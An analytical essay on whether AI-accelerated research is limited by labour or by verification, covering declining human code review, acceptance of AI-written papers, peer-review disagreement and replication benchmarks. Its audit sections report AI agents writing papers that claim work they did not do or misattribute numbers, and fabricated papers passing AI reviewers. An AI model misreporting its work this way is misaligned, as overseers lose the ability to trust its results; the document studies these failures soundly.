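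Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. In the week after an AI-written change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. The difference between these two increases is too small to distinguish from chance, so these developers seem to have been more active in general rather than occupied with repairs. However, at the level of AI use reached by April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced, and their measures don't capture outages or code that becomes harder to maintain.

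This looks like a shortage of review capacity, but it doesn't test review accuracy. Reviews with comments became much less common, while the crude measures of quality hardly changed. The missing comments might have caught few problems that would lead to a reversal, the AI reviewers may have caught the same problems, or the damage may take longer to appear. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so its experience may not be typical.

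### Open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues studied code closer to AI research. They collected pull requests from 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organizations that develop AI in public, and compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents left detectable traces, with October 2025 to June 2026. In early 2024, human reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026 the rate had dropped to 1.44 (36% of the earlier rate) for changes with traces of AI use and 1.82 (46%) for other changes.

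Both rates fell a long way, so the AI authorship that Bodkin and colleagues can detect does not fully explain the decline. However, they rely on labels that some tools add to their output, and OpenAI's command-line agent adds none by default. Some of the "other" changes are therefore AI-written, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

Larger pull requests account for much of the decline. Calculated from the study's monthly totals, the average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 changed lines in early 2024 to about 600 for changes without detected AI and 770 for changes with it. Comments per pull request fell only from about 1.45 to 1.1, with almost no difference between the two groups. Whether reviewers became less attentive depends on what the additional lines contain. The line count includes automatically generated files and copied libraries, which few people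 read closely, and agents may use more lines to do the same thing.

The share of pull requests that received any human review is more stable, but the gap between those with and without detected AI depends on the method of averaging. In June 2026, people reviewed 79% of pull requests without detected AI and 71% of those with it if every pull request counts equally, which gives the most influence to the projects with the most pull requests. When Bodkin and colleagues instead weighted each project by its number of regular contributors, both figures were 78%.

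Accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter had far less review. People reviewed about half of their changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. The June 2026 figure is 44% when only projects active throughout the study are included. Bodkin and colleagues classified these accounts by volume and did not check how much AI they used. They think the overall decline suggests reduced attention, but warn that stable figures would not have proved that anyone understood the code. This is partly why they argue for auditing researchers' comprehension directly.

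Other studies of public code disagree even about whether human review is increasing or decreasing. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same share as for human-written changes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that changes from four of the five agents it covered drew more comments than human changes did, yet merged faster. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes people made together with AI closed without explicit review.

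Some of the conflict probably comes from which tasks people give to agents. Small, well-defined changes merge quickly whoever writes them. When He and colleagues compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-written ones took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. Without such adjustments, a difference in review time may only reflect a difference in the tasks.

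### How often people intervene

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closest to giving a figure for research itself. An AI classifier sorted researchers' sessions with coding agents by outcome and by how long a person would have needed for the task. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had at least one human intervention. Fortune (2026) instead described those hours as the time the agents took, which would probably make the tasks much larger.

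OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was unclear and counted people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers. The figure also measures steering more than review. An intervention could be a five-second correction or the result of a two-hour investigation. Bodkin and colleagues add that the figure doesn't show whether someone understood the agent's code or only reacted to a failure.

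A falling intervention rate is just as ambiguous, because people make fewer corrections both when the AI improves and when they check its work less closely. Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year, even on the most open-ended tasks, and takes this as evidence that Claude's code works. A Claude model judges each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly succeeded without corrections. A mistake that neither the user nor the judge notices would raise the measured success rate.

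OpenAI's data show that by mid-August 2026, its research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If staff spent all their time on review, they would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. If they spent 25% of their time on it, they would have about 5 minutes. That might be enough, since agents can spend much of their time waiting or repeating routine steps. But review time per agent hour will keep shrinking if agent hours grow faster than staff, even if the share of staff time spent on review stays the same.

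Some researchers say they have mostly stopped reading AI output. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent, who placed the company at a stage of AI adoption where people step in only for exceptions. These are individual accounts, and neither gives the number of hours spent on review.

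### Why the review share can fall

Suppose a team's agents produce 100 results a week and people spend an hour reviewing each one. The team works 400 hours a week, so the review share is 25%. A year later, the number of results and the team's total hours are the same, but review takes only 40 hours a week, or 10%. The table gives three ways this could have happened.

| Per week | Checking got easier | AI took over checking | People stopped checking |
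|---|---|---|---|
| Human review hours | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Results a person reviewed | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Minutes per human review | 24 | 60 | 60 |
| Results an AI reviewer read | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Results nobody reviewed | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The review share is identical in all three columns, and the other rows can mislead too. If the people in the last column approved the remaining 60 results without reading them, the log would show 100 human reviews at an average of 24 minutes, the same as in the first column. An observer would need to see how the time was distributed across reviews. Better tools should make most reviews somewhat shorter, whereas rubber-stamping produces a cluster of reviews that last a few seconds. The number of comments is another rough measure of how thorough a review was, although good work also draws few comments.

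Queue length shows whether reviewers are keeping up, but the queue can shrink in all three cases, so it is more useful to track fully reviewed and lightly checked results separately. If checking has become easier, fully reviewed results should move faster. If the queue is shrinking because results bypass reviewers, only the lightly checked ones should speed up, which is roughly what happened at the company He and colleagues studied.

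The most direct test is to count the defects that review misses. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies randomly sample AI output, such as pull requests, data analyses and logs of monitored training runs. For each item, the company would record the kind of human review it had, how much AI helped, and any defects, including how serious they were and when they were found. It could then compare defect rates across levels of review. If checking really got easier, the defect rate should hold steady as human review time falls. If AI took over the checking, results reviewed only by AI should be no worse than those reviewed by a person.

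Comparing defects in human-reviewed output with defects in the rest is unfair if the company sends its riskiest work to people, because that work will contain more defects however good the reviewers are. Having people fully review a small random sample of the output would fix this. A team that stops reviewing will also find fewer defects at first, because the count includes only the defects someone finds. Chan and colleagues warn that existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI ones.

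For code, failing tests and user complaints eventually expose some of what reviewers missed. Nothing comparable exposes errors in an argument about what a behavioral test shows. Alignment researchers could therefore cut back their reviews as much as the software company did and have even less chance of noticing the damage. A seeded-error test would be more useful to them because it doesn't depend on flaws surfacing on their own.

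The three cases also have different implications for whether labor or verification is the limit. If checking got easier without losing accuracy, verification was less of a limit than it seemed. If AI took over the checking, the team gained review capacity but not necessarily accuracy. If people stopped checking, they may have been short of time or may have decided that reading the results achieved little. Giving them spare hours would help distinguish these two reasons. People who had been short of time should start reading again and find flaws. If they find none while later work keeps exposing flaws, the problem is the accuracy of their checking.

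### Alignment teams and capabilities teams

The most important comparison is between alignment and capabilities teams at the same company that use the same agents. If verification is the limit, alignment results should take longer to judge than capabilities results, and reviewers should still disagree after spending that time. If labor is the limit, alignment results may wait longer for a reviewer, but a competent reviewer should be able to judge them about as well as capabilities results.

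If the alignment team spent a larger share of its time reviewing AI output, that would be only weak evidence of a verification limit, because it is also likely in a labor shortage, when a few people check the work of many agents. A smaller share would be no clearer as evidence, because a team that finds checking futile may do less of it.

The effect of an additional hour of review is more informative. Suppose an alignment team and a capabilities team each pick half of their accepted results at random and review them for a second hour. If the alignment reviewers change their minds about as often as the capabilities reviewers, and later checks confirm the new verdicts, more review labor would help both teams. If the alignment reviewers almost never change their minds but later checks keep finding flaws, more hours of the same kind of review won't help. If they almost never change their minds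 and later checks find no flaws, one hour was enough.

The company would have to match similar tasks across the two fields. Even then, alignment researchers may check more carefully because they worry more about errors, and their log could include hours spent reading model output because it is what they study.

Neither OpenAI's September post nor Anthropic's June essay divides its figures between alignment and capabilities teams. Chan and colleagues, reviewing the data available earlier in 2026, wrote that it was unclear whether productivity gains differ between safety teams and others, or how often AI errors escape human review. The easiest remedy they propose is a regular survey asking staff on every team how much time AI saves them on each kind of task, including reviewing AI output. The answers would be subjective, and people tend to leave out work they no longer think of as their job,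 which could include reviewing code at a company where researchers have stopped reading it.

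## Acceptance of AI-written papers

Conference reviewers record a verdict on every paper they read, while code-review logs rarely contain verdicts on research. If AI labor produces research that satisfies experts, AI-written papers should be accepted about as often as human ones. But the acceptance rate also depends on who chooses which papers to submit, where they are submitted, what the reviewers know about them and how often the reviewers are right.

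### What an acceptance rate depends on

Suppose an AI system writes 100 papers, and reviewers would accept 10 of them. If its developers submit all 100, the acceptance rate is 10%. If they read the papers first and submit only the 12 most promising, including 8 of those 10, the rate is 67%. The system is no better in the second case. The rate is higher because the developers selected the papers, and it doesn't account for the hours they spent doing so.

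Developers can also submit many generated papers and report only the acceptances, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions give an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. The position paper *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) cites an estimate of $15 per paper for one system, so 20 papers might cost $300.

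Workshops, which are small meetings attached to a conference, usually have a lower bar for acceptance than the conference itself. At the 2025 meeting of ICLR, a major machine learning conference, one workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, while the main conference accepted 32% (Lu, Lu et al., 2026, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*).

Acceptance also depends on whether reviewers know that an AI system wrote the paper. Peer review is usually blind, so reviewers don't know who wrote what they are reading. If they know that an AI system wrote it, they may look harder for mistakes or dismiss it without much reading. Otherwise, they may trust it as they would a paper by a human author, who has probably at least looked at the data.

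The number of submissions can itself change the acceptance rate. A conference might accept 250 of 1,000 papers and then receive another 1,000 weak papers from automated systems. If it still has 250 places, its rate drops from 25% to 12.5%, though it may treat the original papers as before. If it keeps the rate at 25%, it has to accept 250 more papers, and many of them will be worse.

### From one workshop paper to the conferences of 2026

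In April 2025, *The AI Scientist-v2* reported the first fully AI-generated paper to pass peer review. The Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners had submitted three papers to an ICLR workshop on negative results and the limits of deep learning. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The team withdrew the paper, as they had agreed in advance.

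Lu and colleagues later reported in *Nature* that people filtered the system's output at each stage, checking that ideas fit the workshop and that the code ran and worked as intended, but did not edit the papers. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. The team itself judged that one paper met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

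One acceptance out of three is very little evidence. If three papers each had the workshop's usual 70% chance of acceptance, one or none would be accepted about 22% of the time, so the result can't show whether the system was worse than an ordinary author. It also can't show how the papers that people filtered out would have done.

Later in 2025, the company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper in the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology. People helped with the manuscript, the internal review and the replies to reviewers.

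Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, provides a larger sample. It required an AI system as first author, so submitters had no reason to hide AI authorship. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. Three AI reviewers scored each complete paper, and a human expert also read the 79 with the highest scores. The organizers accepted 48 papers, 19% of the complete submissions and 15% of the total.

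Papers with more human involvement were accepted more often. Authors reported that AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage for 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. That implies an acceptance rate of roughly 12% for these papers and 21% for the rest. *The Denario project* (2025), whose system wrote one of the accepted papers, counts only five fully AI-generated papers among the 48 accepted, which would make their acceptance rate about 8%. Authors assessed their own use of AI, and those who did more of the work themselves may also have been more selective about what they submitted.

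The main conferences of 2026 have added little to this record, partly because of their rules. A workshop chair for ICLR 2026 told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers (*An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*). ICML accepted 6,352 of 23,918 submissions in 2026, or 26.6%, according to *ICML 2026 Review* (Xu, 2026). Splitting that figure by AI authorship would require knowing which authors used AI and how much.

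In the clearest main-conference case of 2026, AI did only part of the work. Researchers used a system called *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) to help extend a method for training neural networks, then thoroughly checked and edited the manuscript. ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted it as a talk. The researchers describe the paper as their own work, with the system used as a tool.

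| Venue | AI-written papers submitted | Accepted | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 workshop | 3 | 1, then withdrawn | Filtered the output at each stage |
| ACL 2025, main proceedings | At least 1 | 1 | Helped with the manuscript, internal review and replies |
| Agents4Science 2025 | 253 complete | 48 | Varied from paper to paper |
| ALIFE 2026, main conference | 1 | 1 | Directed, checked and edited the work |

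More data may come from CAISc 2026, an online conference in July for papers by AI systems, and from a track for AI-led papers in a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

Some conferences now reject papers over AI use without judging the research, which lowers their acceptance rates. The position paper track at NeurIPS (2026) required authors to write the text themselves and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, relying mainly on a program that detects AI-generated prose. ICML rejected 497 papers over AI use in peer review. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), the conference caught reviewers using AI after they had agreed not to. Authors at ICML have to review other submissions, and the conference punished offenders by rejecting their own papers, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*.

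### Research questions graded by people who had already answered them

Kirgis and colleagues, a Princeton-led group, tried to avoid the weaknesses of blind review with what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public, gave it to an AI agent, and asked the paper's original authors to grade the result as conference reviewers. The agent therefore couldn't look up the answer, and each grader had spent months on the same problem.

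One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits that can be measured and controlled by changing the model's weights. For the other, the agent had to design an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when changes in the data made the model less accurate, but not when the changes were harmless.

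Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, extra computing credit, and full access to a virtual machine and the internet. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers. They did all the engineering except for one software bug that people had to fix. People also extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft.

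The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper scored 1. The graders rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5.

The agent on the personality question studied five traits, such as "formal" and "cheerful", that it seemed to have picked by hand. It trained the model on text full of words typical of each trait, then measured the trait mostly by counting those words, which was close to circular. The agent conceded in its main result that changing weights worked no better than an existing method once the two had equal capacity. The grader also found the prose so hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had done.

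The TabPFN agent tested a few warning signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal could work. The grader called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent also proposed a signal that doesn't use the model's internals, but the grader found that it largely repeated earlier methods. On a common measure of detection, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this signal scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data and 0.60 on real ones.

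The logs show where the projects went wrong. The agents started with ideas that the graders considered reasonable and close to their own early approaches, but dropped them after small, weak tests. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again.

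Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent also ran underpowered experiments and made no novel contribution. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It improved on the first agent by finding and using a real dataset in which the data had shifted. The run suggests that the failures weren't specific to one model or set of tools. But no original author graded it, so it supports the diagnosis of those failures more than it supports the scores.

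The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two questions are also a small sample. Several of the lead researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, but they disclose this and have published the reviews. The specific flaws, such as the circular measurement, don't depend on the graders' attitudes.

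The graders could tell what was wrong with the papers, which is the main point for deciding between labor scarcity and verification limits. The agents' own AI reviewer raised many of the same criticisms and never recommended acceptance. This looks like a production problem, because the agents supplied plenty of engineering labor but not enough research judgment. The result is weak evidence about review accuracy, though. Kirgis and colleagues note that, since both papers were bad, the AI reviews might have been perceptive or might reject everything. An experiment with obviously flawed papers also can't show whether the same graders would catch a subtle mistake in a good one.

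### How often two committees disagree

NeurIPS has twice sent some submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that both committees reviewed 166 papers in 2014.

| | Committee B accepted | Committee B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee A accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee A rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. Most of the papers they agreed on were rejected. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

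In 2021, the committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The acceptance rate was 22.7%. Two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of them (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), so review reduced disagreement by only about a third compared with chance.

If a paper has a right verdict and two committees disagree about it, one of them is wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least half their disagreement rate. In 2021, this minimum was 11.5% of all papers, which equals about half the number accepted, since the committees accepted fewer than a quarter of the papers.

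Frequent disagreement between two committees is a sign of low review accuracy, but frequent agreement doesn't establish high accuracy, because both committees can make the same mistakes.

Many papers are borderline, and disagreements about them matter less because there may be no right answer about which to accept. If near misses count as agreement, the 2021 disagreement figure drops to 16.0%. Reviewers can also agree that a result is correct and disagree about whether it is interesting.

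Disagreement might also come from a shortage of review capacity. Kirgis and colleagues argue that rapid growth has left many papers with reviewers who lack the relevant expertise. The two NeurIPS experiments give this only limited support, because disagreement didn't clearly rise between 2014 and 2021 even though the field grew enormously. But both experiments ran before AI systems could write whole papers. The Decoder, in *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, reports that NeurIPS submissions grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. A company that sells a citation checker examined 4,841 accepted papers from 2025 and found at least 100 invented references across 51 of them. At least three people had reviewed each paper. Checking that a reference exists takes no special insight, so the reviewers probably missed these through lack of time or care.

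### Why a high acceptance rate can say little

Let *q* be the share of submitted papers that are sound, *t* the share of sound papers that reviewers accept and *f* the share of unsound papers that they accept. The acceptance rate is

*A* = *q* × *t* + (1 − *q*) × *f*

If *t* and *f* are close together, *A* hardly depends on whether the papers are any good.

Lu and colleagues provide figures that can stand in for *t* and *f*. In the 2021 experiment, human reviewers accepted 48% of the papers that the conference accepted and 17% of those it rejected. For ICLR 2025 papers, an AI reviewer that the team built accepted 83% and 52% of these two groups. Taking the conferences' decisions as correct, the human and AI reviewers both had a balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on the two groups) of 66%. The table shows what would happen if these figures applied to sound and unsound papers.

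| Share of submissions that are sound | Human reviewers: acceptance rate | Sound share of accepted papers | AI reviewer: acceptance rate | Sound share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17% | 0% | 52% | 0% |
| 10% | 20% | 24% | 55% | 15% |
| 50% | 33% | 74% | 68% | 61% |

The AI reviewer would accept 52% of a batch of entirely unsound papers, while human reviewers would accept only 33% of a batch in which half the papers were sound. Comparing the two rates would make the worse batch look better. Real papers aren't simply sound or unsound, and a past conference decision is a poor measure of soundness, but the same problem arises wherever reviewers accept a lot of bad work.

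*BadScientist* (2025) tested whether AI reviewers would accept fabricated papers. An AI agent wrote the papers, using various tricks to make them convincing, and other AI models reviewed them, with acceptance thresholds calibrated on ICLR 2025. Some of the papers passed. The reviewers were models from 2025, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

Ordinary submissions can have the same effect on a lenient reviewer. At Agents4Science, papers needed an average score of 4.0 out of 6 to advance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores averaged 4.23, above that threshold, while GPT-5's averaged 2.30, well below it. The average correlation between pairs of AI reviewers was 0.48. On the 79 papers that a person also scored, Gemini differed from the human score by an average of 2.73 points and GPT-5 by 0.91. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected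 that its authors had left experiments unfinished or reported only the good results.

The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had the same problem. Both gave too much weight to one outside AI reviewing tool's recommendation to accept early drafts, although their other reviewers were far more critical.

AI reviewers find real errors. At Agents4Science, the three AI reviewers flagged numbers that differed between text and tables, and all three identified a contradiction between one paper's abstract and its results. Some conferences use AI reviews to find errors but not to decide which papers to accept. Submissions to AAAI, a general AI conference, doubled to more than 30,000 for 2026. The conference added an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). These reviews contained no scores or recommendations and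 did not replace any human reviewers.

Letting human reviewers use AI seems to change their verdicts very little. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML 2026 that randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to either a ban on AI or a policy allowing limited AI use. The policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. However, 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using AI anyway, which blurs the comparison. The experiment also did not measure whether the verdicts were right.

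### Benchmark papers and conceptual papers

Benchmark-driven papers report results that can be graded automatically, but only experts can judge the arguments in conceptual papers. If AI multiplies submissions of both kinds, the labor-shortage and verification-limit explanations predict different patterns of acceptance.

If labor is scarce, the number of good benchmark papers and the number of good conceptual papers should both grow. Acceptance rates may differ if agents are better at one kind of paper, but committees should agree about conceptual papers nearly as often as about benchmark papers. If reviewers are overloaded, agreement should decline for both kinds and recover when reviewers get more time.

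If verification is the limit, committees should disagree more about conceptual papers, and giving them more time should not help much. The acceptance rate for these papers could be high or low, because reviewers who can't tell good arguments from bad ones might accept whatever is well written or become suspicious and reject almost everything. Disagreement between reviewers is therefore a better signal of a verification limit than the acceptance rate.

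Suspicion of AI writing can affect some kinds of paper more than others. In the NeurIPS position-paper track, the detector flagged every passage in 28.2% of papers, compared with 2.1% of a sample from the evaluations and datasets track. Possible reasons are that agents can write an argument without collecting data and that authors expect weaker checks on arguments. The organizers wrote that AI-generated text shifts the work of verification onto reviewers, and they rejected papers based on how they were written instead of asking reviewers to sort them out. An acceptance rate from this track would mostly reflect that policy.

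At Agents4Science, AI and machine learning papers made up 64.3% of complete submissions and 69.6% of acceptances, which implies acceptance rates of roughly 20% for those papers and 16% for all others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and both groups mix benchmark-driven and conceptual work. *Science or Slop?* (2026) sorts 247 of the submissions by type and finds 171 papers on methods, 46 analyses, 19 frameworks, 6 surveys and 5 benchmarks.

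Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* page gives the topics, scores and levels of AI involvement for both accepted and rejected papers, so anyone could extend this comparison. For example, an analyst could check whether the three AI reviewers disagreed more about frameworks than about methods. The same check isn't possible for human reviewers, because only one human expert scored each of the 79 papers.

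A better test would repeat the NeurIPS experiment with papers sorted in advance by topic and by how much AI contributed. Each paper would go to two committees, and a random half of the reviewers would get twice as much time. Reviewers would record separately whether the main claim follows from the evidence and whether it is important, so that differences in taste don't count as errors. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% disagreement on benchmark papers and 30% on conceptual ones, at the 5% significance level, would require about 300 papers of each kind. A conference the size of ICML has enough submissions.

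If the reviewers and their institutions consent, the organizers could also run a seeded-error test with pairs of papers that are identical except for a planted flaw in one. The gap between the two versions' acceptance rates would estimate *t* − *f* for each topic. A gap that stayed small for conceptual papers even when reviewers had more time would be good evidence for a verification limit.

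## Replication and errors found later

A reviewer who accepts a paper is predicting that its results will hold up. Replication tests that prediction, and errors found later show where it was wrong. Both measure validated output better than acceptance does, but they take longer and cost more.

### Four ways to check a result

Suppose a team reports that a training method cuts a model's rate of deceptive answers from 20% to 5%. Another team could check this in four ways, and success would mean something different each time.

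- **Rerun the same code on the same data.** If the answer is 5% again, the reported number really came from that code. A bug would produce the same wrong answer every time, so the code may still be faulty.
- **Reimplement the method from the paper's description.** Agreement makes a bug in the original code an unlikely cause of the result. Both teams may still have used the same poor test for deception.
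- **Repeat the experiment under changed conditions,** such as new questions, other models or a different measure of deception. Agreement suggests that the effect isn't an accident of one setup.
- **Test transfer to the setting that matters,** which might be a more capable model in real use. Success here is what the developers want, but for alignment it is the hardest to observe. Anthropic reports, for example, that its agents' method for having a weak model supervise a stronger one did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

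A failed reimplementation is always ambiguous, because the original result may have been wrong, the paper may have left out a detail, or the second team may have made a mistake.

Unchecked work could contain many errors whether the constraint is labor or the accuracy of checking. If it is labor, then as checking takes fewer resources, more checks should catch most of the flaws, and fewer should surface later. If it is accuracy, reruns and reimplementations should succeed more often, but results should keep failing to transfer. A high success rate for reruns alone fits both explanations.

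### How well AI does the checking

*CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether an agent can rerun published work. Its 270 tasks are based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The agent gets a paper's code and data, has to make the code run, and answers questions about the output. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and close to 100% of the time fifteen months later.

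Better software around the models accounts for part of the gain. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-5 solved 26.7% of the tasks in their hardest version using the benchmark's own agent software. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model solved 84.6% of a corrected set of tasks in OpenAI's Codex software. The two sets of tasks differ, but a later model, GPT-5.4, solved 51% of one set in the benchmark's software and 95% of the same set in Codex.

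Nadgir and colleagues made the corrections after reading the agents' logs. They found 15 errors in the tasks, such as wrong answer keys, and 20 tasks that an agent could solve without running the code, for instance by reading a saved result. The benchmark remained saturated after these fixes. The best agent solved all 39 tasks in the corrected version, and two agents solved all 19 tasks in a separate set drawn mostly from engineering and physics. However, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) notes that CORE-Bench takes its papers from a platform for runnable code, which favors work that is already reproducible. A perfect score therefore doesn't mean that agents could rerun any paper.

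Replication results are much worse when authors release less. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. The researchers chose one result from each paper in advance, along with a tolerance and a computing budget.

| What the paper's authors released | Best agent's reproduction rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, so the agent had to train the model | 27% |
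| No code, so the agent had to write it | 15% |

The four agents did not include the strongest models of 2026, so these figures probably understate what AI can do. Salunkhe and colleagues mention a human effort published in 2019 that reproduced 162 of 255 different papers (64%) without the authors' code.

The failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average, so more computing time would not have helped most of them. The most common agent error, in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. This looks like a shortage of skilled labor, because the results were easy to grade and the agents often stopped early or worked carelessly.

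In PaperBench, an older test of reimplementation, agents rebuild 20 ICML 2024 papers without the authors' code, and graders score the results using detailed rubrics written with the original authors. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) compares several agent systems on it, including one that runs GPT-5.5. On two of the papers, the best scores were about 32 and 31 out of 100. Two papers can't represent all 20, but these scores suggest that reimplementation was still hard after reruns had become routine. A full evaluation costs about $832, which discourages repeated testing.

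*ReplicatorBench* (2026) comes closer to repeating work under changed conditions. It covers 39 replications in the social and behavioral sciences and withholds the new data, as in a real replication. None of these benchmarks tests transfer.

### What a cheap rerun leaves open

Agents that can rerun code save reviewers time. In a study by Nadgir and colleagues, five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, in 25 sessions with an AI agent and 25 without. The sessions without AI took 2.11 times as long, and the real gap is probably larger because five of those sessions hit the three-hour limit. In 19 of the 25 AI sessions, the agent did everything after the initial setup. A team with a fixed number of hours for reruns could therefore check at least twice as many papers.

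The study did not measure accuracy, because these papers had no verified answers. On the benchmark tasks, where answers were available, the agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a reviewer couldn't save time by rechecking only the answers the agent was unsure about.

A rerun also can't show whether a conclusion follows from the results. The researcher who graded one of the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied thought its results came from "post hoc choices", and rerunning the final script wouldn't show how many alternatives the agent had tried first. In the other paper, the agent concluded from a few failed signals that no signal could work, and rerunning the experiments wouldn't expose that error.

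Repeating an experiment under new conditions can expose some of these problems. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one. Little of the claimed improvement remained once evaluators removed the effect of this selection. An exact rerun of the winning run would have reproduced the inflated number.

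AI checks also create new work for reviewers. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) reports that AI audits of ICML 2026 papers led some authors to confirm errors and correct their work. It also warns that an auditor's mistake can discredit a sound result. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the audit's organizers rechecked every claimed refutation.

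### Audits of AI-written papers

Auditors of AI-written research have an advantage over conference reviewers because agents leave behind their code, logs and intermediate files. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), AI auditors given only the finished paper detected problems at close to chance level. They did significantly better with the code and logs, because they could compare the reported results with everything the agent had tried. Low review accuracy may therefore be due to missing files, which conferences could fix by requiring authors to submit them.

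In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the strictest of the recent audits. Scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15. An AI judge then compared the 135 resulting papers with their code and logs. The judge failed 114 papers (84%) on integrity, most often because a paper reported work the agent hadn't done, didn't match its own code or gave numbers that contradicted the records. No paper met all the scientists' conditions.

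A paper failed if it failed a single item. With 20 items and an independent 95% chance of passing each, a paper would pass all of them only 36% of the time. The pass rate also depends on the judge, GPT-6 Astra, whose own papers passed most often (11 out of 15). When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with another company's model, the agents' vendors ranked in the same order, so favoritism probably doesn't explain the ranking, but twice as many papers passed.

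Human reviewers found problems less often in a different set of papers. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 166 machine learning papers with no human intervention during the research. Volunteers reviewed 140 of them with access to the code, logs and raw data, and at least one reviewer reported an integrity problem in 39 papers (28%). The system's developers recruited the volunteers and ran the study. About a third of the reviewed papers had only one reviewer, so there were fewer chances to notice a problem in them.

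AI review is a poor filter for such problems. *MLReplicate* (2026) covers 45 manuscripts from six research systems. An automated reviewer accepted ten of them. Salunkhe and colleagues report that 59% of human reviews of those ten flagged fabricated or unsupported claims. The share of papers with such claims could be higher or lower.

Many of these errors may be misattributed numbers rather than fabricated ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had people trace 256 numbers from 18 of the *Into the Unknown* papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A program that only checks whether a number appears in the files would accept 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

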